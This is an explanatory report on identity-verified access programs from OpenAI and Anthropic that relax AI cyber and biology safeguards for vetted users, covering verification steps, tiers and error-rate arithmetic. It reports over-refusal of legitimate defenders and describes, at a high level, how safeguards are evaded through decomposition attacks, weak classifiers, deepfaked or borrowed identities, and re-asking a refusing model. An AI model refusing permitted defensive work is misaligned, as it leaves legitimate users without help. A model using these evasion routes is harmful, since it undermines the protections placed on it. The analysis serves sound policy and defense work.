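# Identity-verified access to dual-use AI capabilities: how the programs work and what they cost

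## Why AI developers ask who the user is

AI developers train their models to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm, and many also run software to catch what the training misses. Some developers now offer trusted-access programs, which relax these safeguards for vetted people and organizations, mainly network defenders, life scientists and enterprise customers. Applicants show who they are, and usually what work they do, and in return the system helps them with tasks it refuses for everyone else.

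AI developers ask who the user is because people with opposite purposes can send the same request. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its program for security work, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its systems before a criminal does, could type that, and so could a criminal who has stolen the code and wants a way in. The same list of flaws would be useful to both. They differ in whether the code's owner agreed to the search and in what they do with the list afterwards. A developer can't establish either from the prompt, because anyone can write "my code".

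OpenAI's cyber abuse policy forbids dual-use activity "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Nobody could apply that rule from the text of a request alone, because it depends on the user's intent and authorization.

In this report, a dual-use capability is something an AI system can do that serves both legitimate work and serious harm, such as writing a working software exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The term "dual use" is older than identity-verified access programs. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) applied it to technologies with both peaceful and military uses or, more generally, both beneficial and harmful ones. Precedents include cryptography and nuclear technology.

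Developers commonly police such capabilities with a misuse classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or outputs and blocks, reroutes or flags those in a restricted category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes classifiers that output a probability of harm. The developer picks the score at which the system steps in. With a low threshold, the system turns away honest users (over-refusal), and with a high one it helps some dishonest users (under-refusal), so tuning against only one error makes the other worse. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) includes both a user who asks a model to polish a phishing email and one who asks the same model to draft a reply that wastes a scammer's time.

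A better classifier can reduce both harmful answers and mistaken refusals when the text of a request gives some clue to the sender's intent, but it can't separate identical requests because it gives them the same score. Suppose that one in fifty people who send a certain sentence mean harm. Even a perfect classifier could determine only that each sender has a 2% chance of being an attacker. A developer who has only the text to go on must either help the attacker or refuse the forty-nine other people as well.

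Some models on the market freely give out high-risk information while others refuse harmless science, according to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle risky biology.

### What a claim in the conversation is worth

The obvious remedy is for users to explain themselves. Anyone can type "I am a security researcher", though, and attackers do.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate cybersecurity defenders, including those who say they are authorized. The study used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The three models studied (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students mentioned their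 authorization, for instance by writing that they were on the "blue team" of defenders, and 11.6% of the prompts in which students did not.

Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something alarming, which could explain that gap. To check, Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused prompts without the claim of permission, and the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The wording seems to explain most of the gap, although some of the drop may be chance, since a model can answer on a second try what it refused on the first. The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate talk of authorization with jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards).

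The exact rates deserve little weight today because all three models date from 2024 and the count of refusals includes vague answers as well as flat denials. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the model's age. Attackers would type the sentence if models believed it, and honest users gain nothing by telling the truth if models ignore it.

The developer, or a company it hires, can instead check a user's identity document, employer or professional certificate outside the conversation and store the result with the account. The system then consults that record, which the user cannot change by writing a cleverer prompt. Faking the record takes a forged document or a borrowed identity, and a person who misuses the access has left a name on file. The record is evidence of identity and standing but gives little evidence of intent, since a criminal may hold a genuine passport.

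As early as 2022, *Structured access* described vetting users as an alternative to weakening the model. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data. Or it could keep the knowledge in the model, vet users, and deny access to anyone who hopes to use it for diagnosis.

### Wybitul's access-control proposal

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a system based on this idea for grey-zone requests, which may be harmful or harmless depending on who is asking and why. The system refuses these requests by default, and users unlock particular categories of knowledge by proving facts about themselves.

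The developer first works with domain experts to sort sensitive topics into categories by field and risk. Existing lists, such as laboratory biosafety levels, are too coarse because they classify whole organisms or compounds. Working with one dangerous pathogen involves separate pieces of knowledge about how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and run the equipment. Experts would rate each piece by how often it is used for harmless purposes and how often for harmful ones.

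Marshall and colleagues have since done a version of this sorting for biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test prompts in three sets: 249 on the narrow topics most relevant to catastrophe, which a model should refuse for general users; 149 on dual-use research, which it could answer for verified scientists; and 144 on biology that is ordinary or only sounds risky, which it should always answer. Experts can evidently draw such lines. But a prompt entered the set only once its reviewers agreed on it, so the set may leave out the most disputed cases, which a working system would have the most trouble handling.

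Next, the developer sets a verification requirement for each category. In Wybitul's illustration, basic pathogen biology needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an identity check, and knowledge about viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. He would use existing verification services and estimates that an identity check would have a one-time cost of roughly $2 per user. The identity check mainly deters misuse and leaves a trail for investigators. The certificate also shows that some authority has already trusted the person with hazardous material.

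Then comes classification. While the model generates an answer, the system checks whether the output falls into a restricted category and, if so, whether the user holds the matching credential. Wybitul considers three ways to build this:

- The developer could train separate models, some without the restricted knowledge. An attacker cannot extract what is absent, but maintaining dozens of variants is impractical.
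- A single model could keep each kind of restricted knowledge in its own module, and the module's activation would trigger the credential check. An attacker who suppressed the module to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge in it. This method exists only in theory.
- A misuse classifier could watch the output from outside the model. Developers already know how to do this, but the classifier is often weaker than the model it watches, to save time, and attackers exploit the difference.

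The last step is a graduated response. If the classifier's confidence is high and the user lacks the credential, the system refuses and names the verification that would unlock the answer. If confidence is low, the system might generate the answer but log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before showing it to the user.

The design is also meant to counter decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful question into several that look harmless. A model would refuse to explain how to alter a virus to escape the immune system, but it might well explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A student could ask that question, but the answer is also one piece of the harmful project. Under Wybitul's scheme, the attacker can no longer collect the pieces through clever phrasing alone and also needs a credential.

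Wybitul built no working system and enrolled no users, and he notes that nobody had validated any of the three methods for classifying content by risk.

### Two claims that need separate tests

Wybitul makes two arguments for access controls, and they differ in who pays.

One argument for verification is that it could reduce over-refusal. If a developer requires verification only for requests that the system would otherwise refuse, honest users can still accept the refusal, or they can prove who they are and get an answer. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement over the status quo and says that safety need not suffer, because developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries.

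The other concerns under-refusal. Here the developer restricts knowledge that was previously open, so even if the system works perfectly, honest users must now go through verification to get what they already had. Wybitul accepts this but argues that the burden is small in pathogen biology. He estimates that even a system so badly calibrated that it required verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing classifier system that wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

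The 0.85% comes from a keyword search. Wybitul took a dataset of one million anonymized conversations with Anthropic's Claude, grouped by topic, and added up the topics whose labels contained strings such as "virus", "patho" and "infect". The list also included "cell", "neuro" and "protei", which match a good deal of biology unrelated to pathogens, so the figure is probably too high for the conversations he searched. However, those conversations came only from the Free and Pro versions of the Claude app, and professional laboratories may well use the model through other routes. The figure is also an average, and the burden would be uneven. Most users would never encounter the check, while a virologist would encounter it immediately and could do little work before passing it. The 0.85% is therefore useful to a developer deciding whether the friction is tolerable overall, but it is almost no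 guide to the effect on a virologist who can't obtain the certificate.

The first claim is safer for honest users, because an applicant whom the developer turns away loses only time and personal data. The risk falls on third parties. A trusted-access program gives the restricted capability to everyone who passes its checks, including any attacker, whereas blanket refusal gives it to nobody as long as the refusal holds.

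Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them intend misuse. Approving one of the 100 is a false acceptance, and turning away one of the other 9,900 is a false rejection. If the check stops 95 of the 100, the program has armed five attackers; if it stops half, it has armed fifty. The program does more good than harm when

(honest users approved × benefit to each) > (attackers approved × added harm from each).

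The word "added" matters because some attackers would have jailbroken the model anyway or found what they wanted elsewhere. Better equipping thousands of defenders may justify enabling five more people to find flaws in web software, but no benefit would justify giving five more people serious help toward a pandemic pathogen. Wybitul's first claim therefore holds only where the wrong people are rarely approved, and the acceptable error rate depends on the worst thing the capability can do. He doesn't estimate how often verification would fail. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the form for its Daybreak program, OpenAI describes the checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and relies on them in combination with other safeguards.

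The claim also requires that the default for unverified users stay the same. Once a verified route exists, a stricter default is easier for the developer to adopt, because it can send professionals who complain to the application form. In February 2026, OpenAI announced its new program together with stronger baseline safeguards for all users, and warned that developers and security professionals might be affected while it calibrated its classifiers. For a defender whose requests went through in January but tripped a classifier in February, verification only restores earlier access, so the program fits Wybitul's second case, with its drawbacks, even if it looks like the first.

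### Other proposals from 2025, and the programs that followed

Cybersecurity researchers proposed a strategy called differential access, which starts from defenders' needs. The developer measures how capable its model is at cyber tasks and restricts access more tightly as capability rises. It promotes the least capable models to everyone, manages access to more capable ones, and denies access to the most capable by default. Even at the strictest level, a few selected defenders get access, because without it they would be exposed to attackers who steal similar tools or get them from openly released models. In one illustrative scheme, makers of operating systems get nearly unrestricted use, while smaller security firms may use the model to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw but not to plan an attack on a named target. The drawback is that the best-resourced defenders get access first, and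 poorly funded hospitals and water utilities may fall further behind.

Shah and colleagues borrowed more from banking. They suggest that a developer write down which uses justify access, ask applicants for a statement of intended use, and then run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks use to establish who a customer is and whether there is reason to refuse them. For an AI developer, this could mean checking government identification, searching terrorist lists and news reports, and reviewing the applicant's past queries. Monitoring continues after approval, since a sudden rise in usage or a change in account ownership may mean that the stated purpose no longer holds. Shah and colleagues describe two ways to limit dual-use capabilities to approved users. Everyone can use the same model, with a permission check only when someone requests a dual-use capability, or approved users can get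 a separate, secured version while the public version lacks the capability.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, treats know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a way to avoid restricting science too heavily. Verified virologists would get access to dual-use capabilities, and developers could keep safeguards on new anonymous accounts while removing them for enterprise customers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect identity checks to deter attackers and make bans harder to evade, because a banned user would have to pass verification again. The exemption for enterprise customers is the weakest part of the proposal, because a contract with a company is poor evidence about each of its employees. The paper does list validating KYC information among the "wicked problems" of AI risk, which need constant adaptation and have no purely technical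 fix.

By April 2026 the general idea had become company policy at OpenAI. The premise of OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) is that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The company's steps in that direction, some of them overlapping with the proposals above, were:

- April 2025: API organization verification, which IT Brew (2025) covered that month
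- February 5, 2026: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber
- Between February and June 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber
- Before June 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber
- By September 2026: OpenAI's Daybreak

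## How identity and professional standing are checked

By October 2026, OpenAI (for Daybreak) and Anthropic (for its Claude models) were checking applicants before relaxing cyber safeguards for them. The help page *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on October 6, 2026, sets out Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's help pages have no fixed date but were current that month.

Both companies want to know whether an applicant is a real person, belongs to the organization they name, does the work they describe, and will use the access as they say. Applicants can send documents that help establish the first three. No document directly shows what someone will do after approval, so the companies have to infer it from the other evidence and get a written promise.

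### From application to decision

Daybreak Blue is the lower of Daybreak's two tiers and the only one that accepts individual applications. An independent researcher who wants access must secure her account before OpenAI checks her identity. She needs a paid plan and two secure sign-in methods, at least one of them a hardware security key, which is a physical device holding a sign-in secret that nobody can copy off it. After she saves her recovery keys, OpenAI signs her out of every device, and she must sign back in before she can start the identity check. When she has finished the check, she chooses the key she will use for Daybreak and looks up the result.

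Identity proofing connects a real person to the account when she applies, and the key protects that account each time she signs in afterwards, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains.

Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but doesn't say how much weight each carries. It turns down anyone under 18. A user on OpenAI's community forum, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, described passing the identity check and still getting a message that his identity "couldn't be verified" or his "account is ineligible". His report is unconfirmed, and he suspected a bug. The message doesn't specify which of the two reasons applies, so an applicant who receives it can't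 tell whether retrying with a better photograph would help.

Organizations that apply to Anthropic choose among three tiers, and reviews take longer for tiers that permit riskier work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days on Defense Access, which covers work such as malware analysis. It aims to decide within two weeks on Red Team Access, which covers authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, though high demand was making these reviews longer in October 2026. Specialized Access, which covers testing systems such as power grids, has no target time because Anthropic and the US government review every applicant together in depth. An organization that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

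### Identity proofing

Both developers use Persona, a company that runs identity checks for other businesses. The applicant photographs an identity document and may also have to take a live selfie, which the system compares with the photo on the document.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driver's licenses and national identity cards from most countries as acceptable. The applicant must have the physical document in hand, and Anthropic refuses photocopies, screenshots, scans, photos of photos and digital IDs such as mobile driver's licenses. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* has nearly the same list and adds that the document must be unexpired and show a full name, a date of birth and an unobstructed portrait. Neither company gives its reasons, but an image file is easier to alter than a physical document, and a camera pointed at the document can pick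 up signs of tampering that a scan may hide.

The selfie is meant to catch someone using another person's passport, but both companies say only that they may ask for a selfie. Without one, the check shows that the applicant has the document, which is weaker evidence than a matching face. Neither company says on its page whether Persona also checks with the issuing government that the document is genuine.

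Screening looks beyond the document. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI's process for individuals includes know-your-customer checks and "trust signals such as device health". OpenAI doesn't list the signals, and its support staff will not explain the checks behind a result. This secrecy makes the process harder to game but also harder for outsiders to judge.

Three kinds of fraud could defeat identity proofing. An applicant could use a forged document that pairs their own face with a false name. They could also use someone else's genuine document with a deepfaked selfie, in which software presents a synthetic face to the camera. Or they could borrow an identity by having its real owner complete the check, perhaps for money, and then hand over the account. Better document inspection and face matching help against forgeries and deepfakes, but they can't detect a borrowed identity because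 the document and the face are both genuine and match.

OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, so a gang that wants ten verified accounts needs ten people's documents.

### Organization verification

Organization verification establishes that an organization exists and that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI's first version, in April 2025, was called API organization verification, after the interface other companies use to build on its models. It checked less than its name suggested, since IT Brew reported that it required a government ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify one organization every 90 days, so one person could verify about four a year. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) noted that some organizations might not qualify. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the process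 a "baby step" and pointed out to IT Brew that it verified organizations and not their individual users. She also warned that criminals could hijack a credential after the check.

Trusted Access for Cyber began with automated identity checks. In April 2026, OpenAI added tiers for customers willing to do more to authenticate themselves as defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

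By October 2026, OpenAI had a separate check for businesses. The organization supplies its address and its legal name exactly as it appears in official records. If asked, it also supplies a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorized to complete the process. OpenAI may compare these details with official business or tax records, examine the documents and run "compliance or risk screening". Anthropic also asks for the legal name, address and registration number, and it verifies the applicant's identity.

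A register entry is good evidence that a company exists, but it doesn't connect the applicant to the company, since in many countries anyone can look up a company's name, address and number. Anthropic therefore asks organizations to apply from an account with the company's email domain where they have one, and only an owner or administrator of the company's Claude account may submit the application. A company email address is hard for a stranger to get because the employer controls who receives one. But it doesn't show the holder's job, since a receptionist's address has the same domain as the head of security's.

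Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google run a command in their cloud account so that Anthropic can confirm they administer it. This is harder to fake than a letter of authority because it tests control directly. But it confirms only control of the cloud account, so someone who set up an account for a shell company would also pass.

### Evidence of professional work

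Applicants for Defense Access describe their security work, complete the identity or business check and accept the terms. Anthropic asks for much more from applicants for Red Team Access, because that tier lets users write exploits and stage attacks. The materials they must send depend on who they are.

An established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name:

- a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, for finding one of them
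- a listing as an organization that may assign CVE numbers
- full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- an accreditation for security testing, such as CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme

A smaller firm with none of these must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, and at least two testers with offensive security certifications, such as OSCP. It must also supply a client reference, a statement of work or a test report from the last twelve months, with confidential details blacked out.

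An in-house red team, whose members attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses, must show that the employer has a real security program. A current ISO 27001 certificate, the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, or a bug bounty program that has paid outside researchers for at least a year would be enough. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide certifications, public research or a redacted internal report. Government teams provide much the same, except for the proof of a security program. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval in any of these cases.

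Some of these items are easier for Anthropic to check than others. It prefers links to sources the applicant doesn't control, such as a public registry, a certification directory or the issuer's own page, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the person or organization under review. A CVE credit is easy to verify this way, but a redacted test report is harder because the applicant wrote it and removed the details a reviewer could have confirmed with the client.

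The rest is self-attestation, a signed statement that the developer may accept without checking. For Red Team Access, an organization attests that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outbound network traffic. Software can later test some attestations. For example, Anthropic's developer console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's rules on access keys. Console settings can't show whether the employer ran background checks.

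A company that applies through OpenAI's enterprise form warrants that its answers are true, and the person who signs claims the authority to do so. False information is a material breach of contract. The customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the approved credentials in violation of the terms, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. These terms have the least effect on the applicants most likely to lie or misuse access. A bank or a hospital would take them seriously, but a criminal applying through a shell company has no assets to lose and no intention of appearing in court.

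| What the developer wants to know | Evidence it can compare with an outside source | Evidence that rests on the applicant's word |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person real? | Physical government ID, sometimes with a live selfie | The name on the account |
| Do they belong to the organization? | Business register, company email domain, control of the company's cloud account | A statement of authority to sign |
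| Do they do the work they describe? | CVE credits, certification directories, accreditations, published research | Redacted reports, team size, the description of planned work |
| Will they use access as stated? | None | A promise to keep to approved uses, and confirmation that each test has permission |

Genuine professional credentials can also show skill without showing how someone will use it. A certification in offensive security proves that someone can break into computers, a skill that penetration testers and criminals share. A CVE credit is somewhat better evidence, since it usually means the person reported a flaw instead of quietly exploiting it, but it covers only one occasion. Accreditations and long client histories are probably the best evidence of future conduct, because their holders have built a business that a scandal would ruin. But relying on them favors established firms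 and may leave newcomers out.

### Letting the employer choose the users

For larger customers, the developer checks the organization and then lets its administrator decide which employees get access. This is delegated vetting. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the sequence:

1. The organization fills in an intake form.
2. Persona emails the contact named on the form and carries out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of know-your-customer.
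3. OpenAI runs its own checks of eligibility and suitability, and decides which tiers the organization may use.
4. The organization's own administrators switch access on for chosen users, groups or projects. It is off by default.

OpenAI's terms restrict access to staff with a valid need, but the onboarding steps don't include a document check for each employee. Anyone in the company may start an application for Daybreak, but an administrator must approve and submit it.

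Anthropic's access rules depend on the customer's plan. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator assigns access by role. On a Team plan, approval for Defense Access covers every user, and the customer cannot limit it to security staff. The riskier tiers have tighter limits. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, and administrators may add only people from the team named in the application. If an organization exceeds the limit in the developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. A company cannot add outside testers itself, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to submit its own application.

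There are good reasons to delegate these checks to employers. An employer has interviewed its staff, seen their work and perhaps checked their criminal records, so it knows far more about them than Persona can learn from a passport and a selfie. It can also discipline them. A developer that insisted on checking each of several thousand employees itself would probably lose large customers.

But delegated vetting makes the developer depend on the judgment of an administrator it may know only by name. A careless administrator might approve the whole engineering department to avoid further requests. In a front company, the administrator is part of the fraud, and once the company has been accepted, he can add users without having to deceive the developer again. The check on the organization is therefore much more important, since wrongly accepting one organization can admit 75 people.

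### How much a check changes the odds

The value of all this evidence depends on how differently honest and malicious applicants fare. There is a simple formula for it, in which odds means the number of malicious people for each honest one:

odds of misuse after approval = odds before × (share of malicious applicants approved ÷ share of honest applicants approved)

The fraction determines how much the developer learns from the check. If the check approves 90% of both groups, the fraction is 1 and the developer learns nothing, however many documents the check collected.

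Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply and 10 of them are malicious. The check passes 90% of the honest applicants and 10% of the malicious ones. The developer then approves 8,991 honest applicants and one malicious one, and rejects 999 honest applicants and nine malicious ones. The malicious share falls from 1 in 1,000 applicants to 1 in 8,992 approved users, but the developer turns away 111 honest people for each malicious one. This imbalance arises because malicious applicants are rare, and a somewhat better check would not remove it.

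Small changes to the assumptions matter a lot:

| Invented case, 10,000 applicants | Malicious users approved | Honest applicants rejected | Odds after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious; 10% of them and 90% of honest applicants pass | 1 | 999 | 1 to 8,991 |
| The same, but half of the malicious applicants pass | 5 | 999 | about 1 to 1,800 |
| The first case, but everyone may try three times | about 3 | about 10 | about 1 to 3,700 |
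| The first case, but with 100 malicious applicants | 10 | 990 | 1 to 891 |

Allowing three tries lets in nearly all the honest applicants, but it also almost triples the number of malicious ones who get in. The calculation assumes that each try is independent, which is too simple. Someone whose photo was blurry will probably pass next time, while someone whose country isn't supported will fail every time. The best retry policy for a developer lets applicants fix honest mistakes without giving forgers more practice.

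If an identity check and a professional check each cut the odds of wrongly approving an applicant to a third, together they cut them to a ninth, provided they fail independently. Often they won't, and the second check then adds less protection. For example, an impostor who has taken over the identity of a real, certified penetration tester passes the identity check and then presents a certificate in the matching name. Anthropic's rule that names must match stops an applicant from combining one person's passport with another's certificate, but not from using one stolen identity for both checks.

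OpenAI's and Anthropic's program pages give no rates of false acceptance or false rejection, and no results from tests with forged documents, deepfaked selfies or borrowed identities. Anthropic published test results with its October 2026 expansion, but according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), they measure how many tasks the safeguards block in each tier, not whether the right people are in it.

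OpenAI has disclosed one verification failure, in its troubleshooting guide for Daybreak. OpenAI says that it corrected a technical issue in the process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and told the users to apply again under the current requirements. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected, what went wrong or whether anyone misused the access.

A developer could estimate the rate of false rejections by having people thoroughly review a sample of rejected applicants. False acceptances are harder to measure, because a successful impostor looks like an honest customer until he does something wrong, and perhaps even afterwards. The developer would have to hire testers to apply with forged papers and borrowed identities, then count how many were accepted. Even this would test the check only against the methods the testers thought of.

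### What a rejected applicant can still use

In the invented example, the check turned away nine malicious applicants. That prevented misuse only if they had nothing comparable to use instead. The obvious substitute is an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own machines without an identity check, and remove its safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models at cyber work by 4 to 7 months. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

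The range comes from two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, which gives the 4-month figure. In the second kind, the model has to attack a simulated network from start to finish on its own. The main network has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was released almost 7 months earlier.

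AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them and they lack the active defenders real attackers would face. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underestimate them. The estimate covers only cyber skills and can't be applied to biology. The lag will grow if open models don't soon match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026, and the estimate can't be used to predict whether they will.

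Refusals and price were not much of an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study, sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again. A long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek made less progress.

Rejected attackers can still use the best open model, so they mostly lose only the restricted model's additional capabilities. For cyber work, open models may catch up within a few months. If six of the nine malicious applicants could do what they had planned with an open model, the check prevented misuse by three. Many of the 999 honest applicants whom the developer wrongly rejected can also use the open model, so they too lose only the additional capabilities.

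Developers therefore have the strongest case for requiring documents when a capability is new and no open model comes close to matching it. As open models catch up, each rejection prevents less harm, but applicants still have to hand over a passport and a selfie.

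## What approval unlocks for cyber defenders

Approval changes how the developer's system handles a user's account, but it doesn't retrain the model. How much approval can change depends on which part of the system was blocking the user's requests.

A refusal can come from a misuse classifier or from the model's own training. A developer can relax the classifier for a single account, but training is harder to undo for one customer because its effects are in the model's parameters, which all users share. The simplest solution is to give the approved customer a different model trained to refuse less.

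OpenAI uses both methods, and their effects differed widely in its own test. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed advanced security requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, removes the system-level guardrails around Sol, but this raised the figure only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused nearly all the requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

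In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model, refused, and so did Sol, both with and without Blue.

OpenAI designed this test itself and didn't say how many requests it contains. The requests involve the riskiest kinds of security work, so the 2.0% doesn't mean Blue is useless for analyzing malware or checking a patch.

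### One request through OpenAI's system

Suppose that a bank's security engineer has read about a flaw in a web framework and wants to know whether it endangers the bank. She asks an OpenAI model, through the API, to write a working exploit that she can run against a test copy of the bank's website. Under OpenAI's rules as of November 30, 2026, several things have to be in place before she gets relaxed safeguards:

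1. **Organization.** The bank needs Daybreak approval. This changes nothing yet, because OpenAI leaves all Daybreak controls off until the customer turns them on.
2. **Project.** API customers divide their work into projects, each with its own keys. An owner of the bank's API organization must turn on the approved tier for a particular project. The default project isn't eligible, and someone who owns only the project can't change the setting. The change takes up to about 15 minutes.
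3. **Key.** The engineer must send her request with a key from that project. A key from another project doesn't carry the access.
4. **Model.** Her request names a model, and the bank's approval must cover it.
5. **Access setting.** Her request includes a field called `access_programs.cyber`, which she sets to Blue, Red or standard. For GPT-6 Sol she must choose Blue even if the bank has Red approval. Choosing Red doesn't switch her to a specialist model, so she has to name that model herself.

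If she uses Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and signs in with a ChatGPT account, the bank's administrator gives her access through a workspace role. She then has to turn on a Daybreak toggle before sending the request.

Her request can still fail. OpenAI describes system-level messages that block, slow or reroute a request before the model completes it, and the API may return an error called `cyber_policy`. The model may also refuse. In a sample refusal that OpenAI shows new customers, it won't build the exploit but offers to write a defensive checker and document how to fix the flaw.

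Because access is set on each request, the bank can keep standard safeguards on its customer chatbot and relax them only for its security team, even if both use the same OpenAI organization. But this also makes refusals harder to interpret, because the engineer may have used the wrong key, left out the field or reached a real policy limit. OpenAI warns that a refusal doesn't by itself confirm that access is missing.

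### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI named the first organizations in Trusted Access for Cyber in April 2026, two months after it announced the program. They included large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. OpenAI also committed $10 million in API credits to security work, with early grants to Socket and Semgrep, which work on securing the components software is built from, and to the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and Britain so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

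By June the program had three levels, which OpenAI matched to different kinds of work. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards to review code and write patches. Verified defenders got the same model with "more precise safeguards" for tasks such as malware analysis and confirming that a reported flaw is real. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorized attacks, including penetration testing, and required stronger verification. OpenAI announced the full version of that model on June 22 in *Daybreak* (2026), along with an expansion of its wider set of security tools.

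OpenAI introduced the current tiers, Blue and Red, on August 10. Blue relaxes safeguards on general-purpose models, and Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security work. At launch, OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organizations. On November 20, individuals lost API access to Blue and could keep using it only through Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026). By November 30, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had it as an exception.

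OpenAI's Daybreak Red Team is separate from the Red tier, despite the similar name. Its AI agents test a customer's web applications within set limits and then check whether a patch stops the exploit (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, 2026).

What a tier relaxes depends on the model. OpenAI listed these combinations on November 30, 2026:

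| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval for this model |

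An independent researcher with Blue therefore doesn't get fewer refusals on Astra or on the 6.1 and 6.2 models. To get fewer refusals, she has to use an older model. OpenAI had reason to be careful with Astra, whose release it delayed in August because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In mid-November OpenAI said it was working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. Two weeks later it listed an exception for Blue users in organizations with Red approval, which doesn't help anyone who applied alone.

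The specialist models in Red aren't better at everything. In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but Sol with Blue did best on a harder exploit test under the standard step limit. Sol was also better at finding and reporting flaws in a codebase. OpenAI attributes this to the specialist model's reports, which were sometimes shorter and less detailed. In August, the main benefit of Red was therefore access to a model that would attempt the work, and it was less clear that the model was more skilled.

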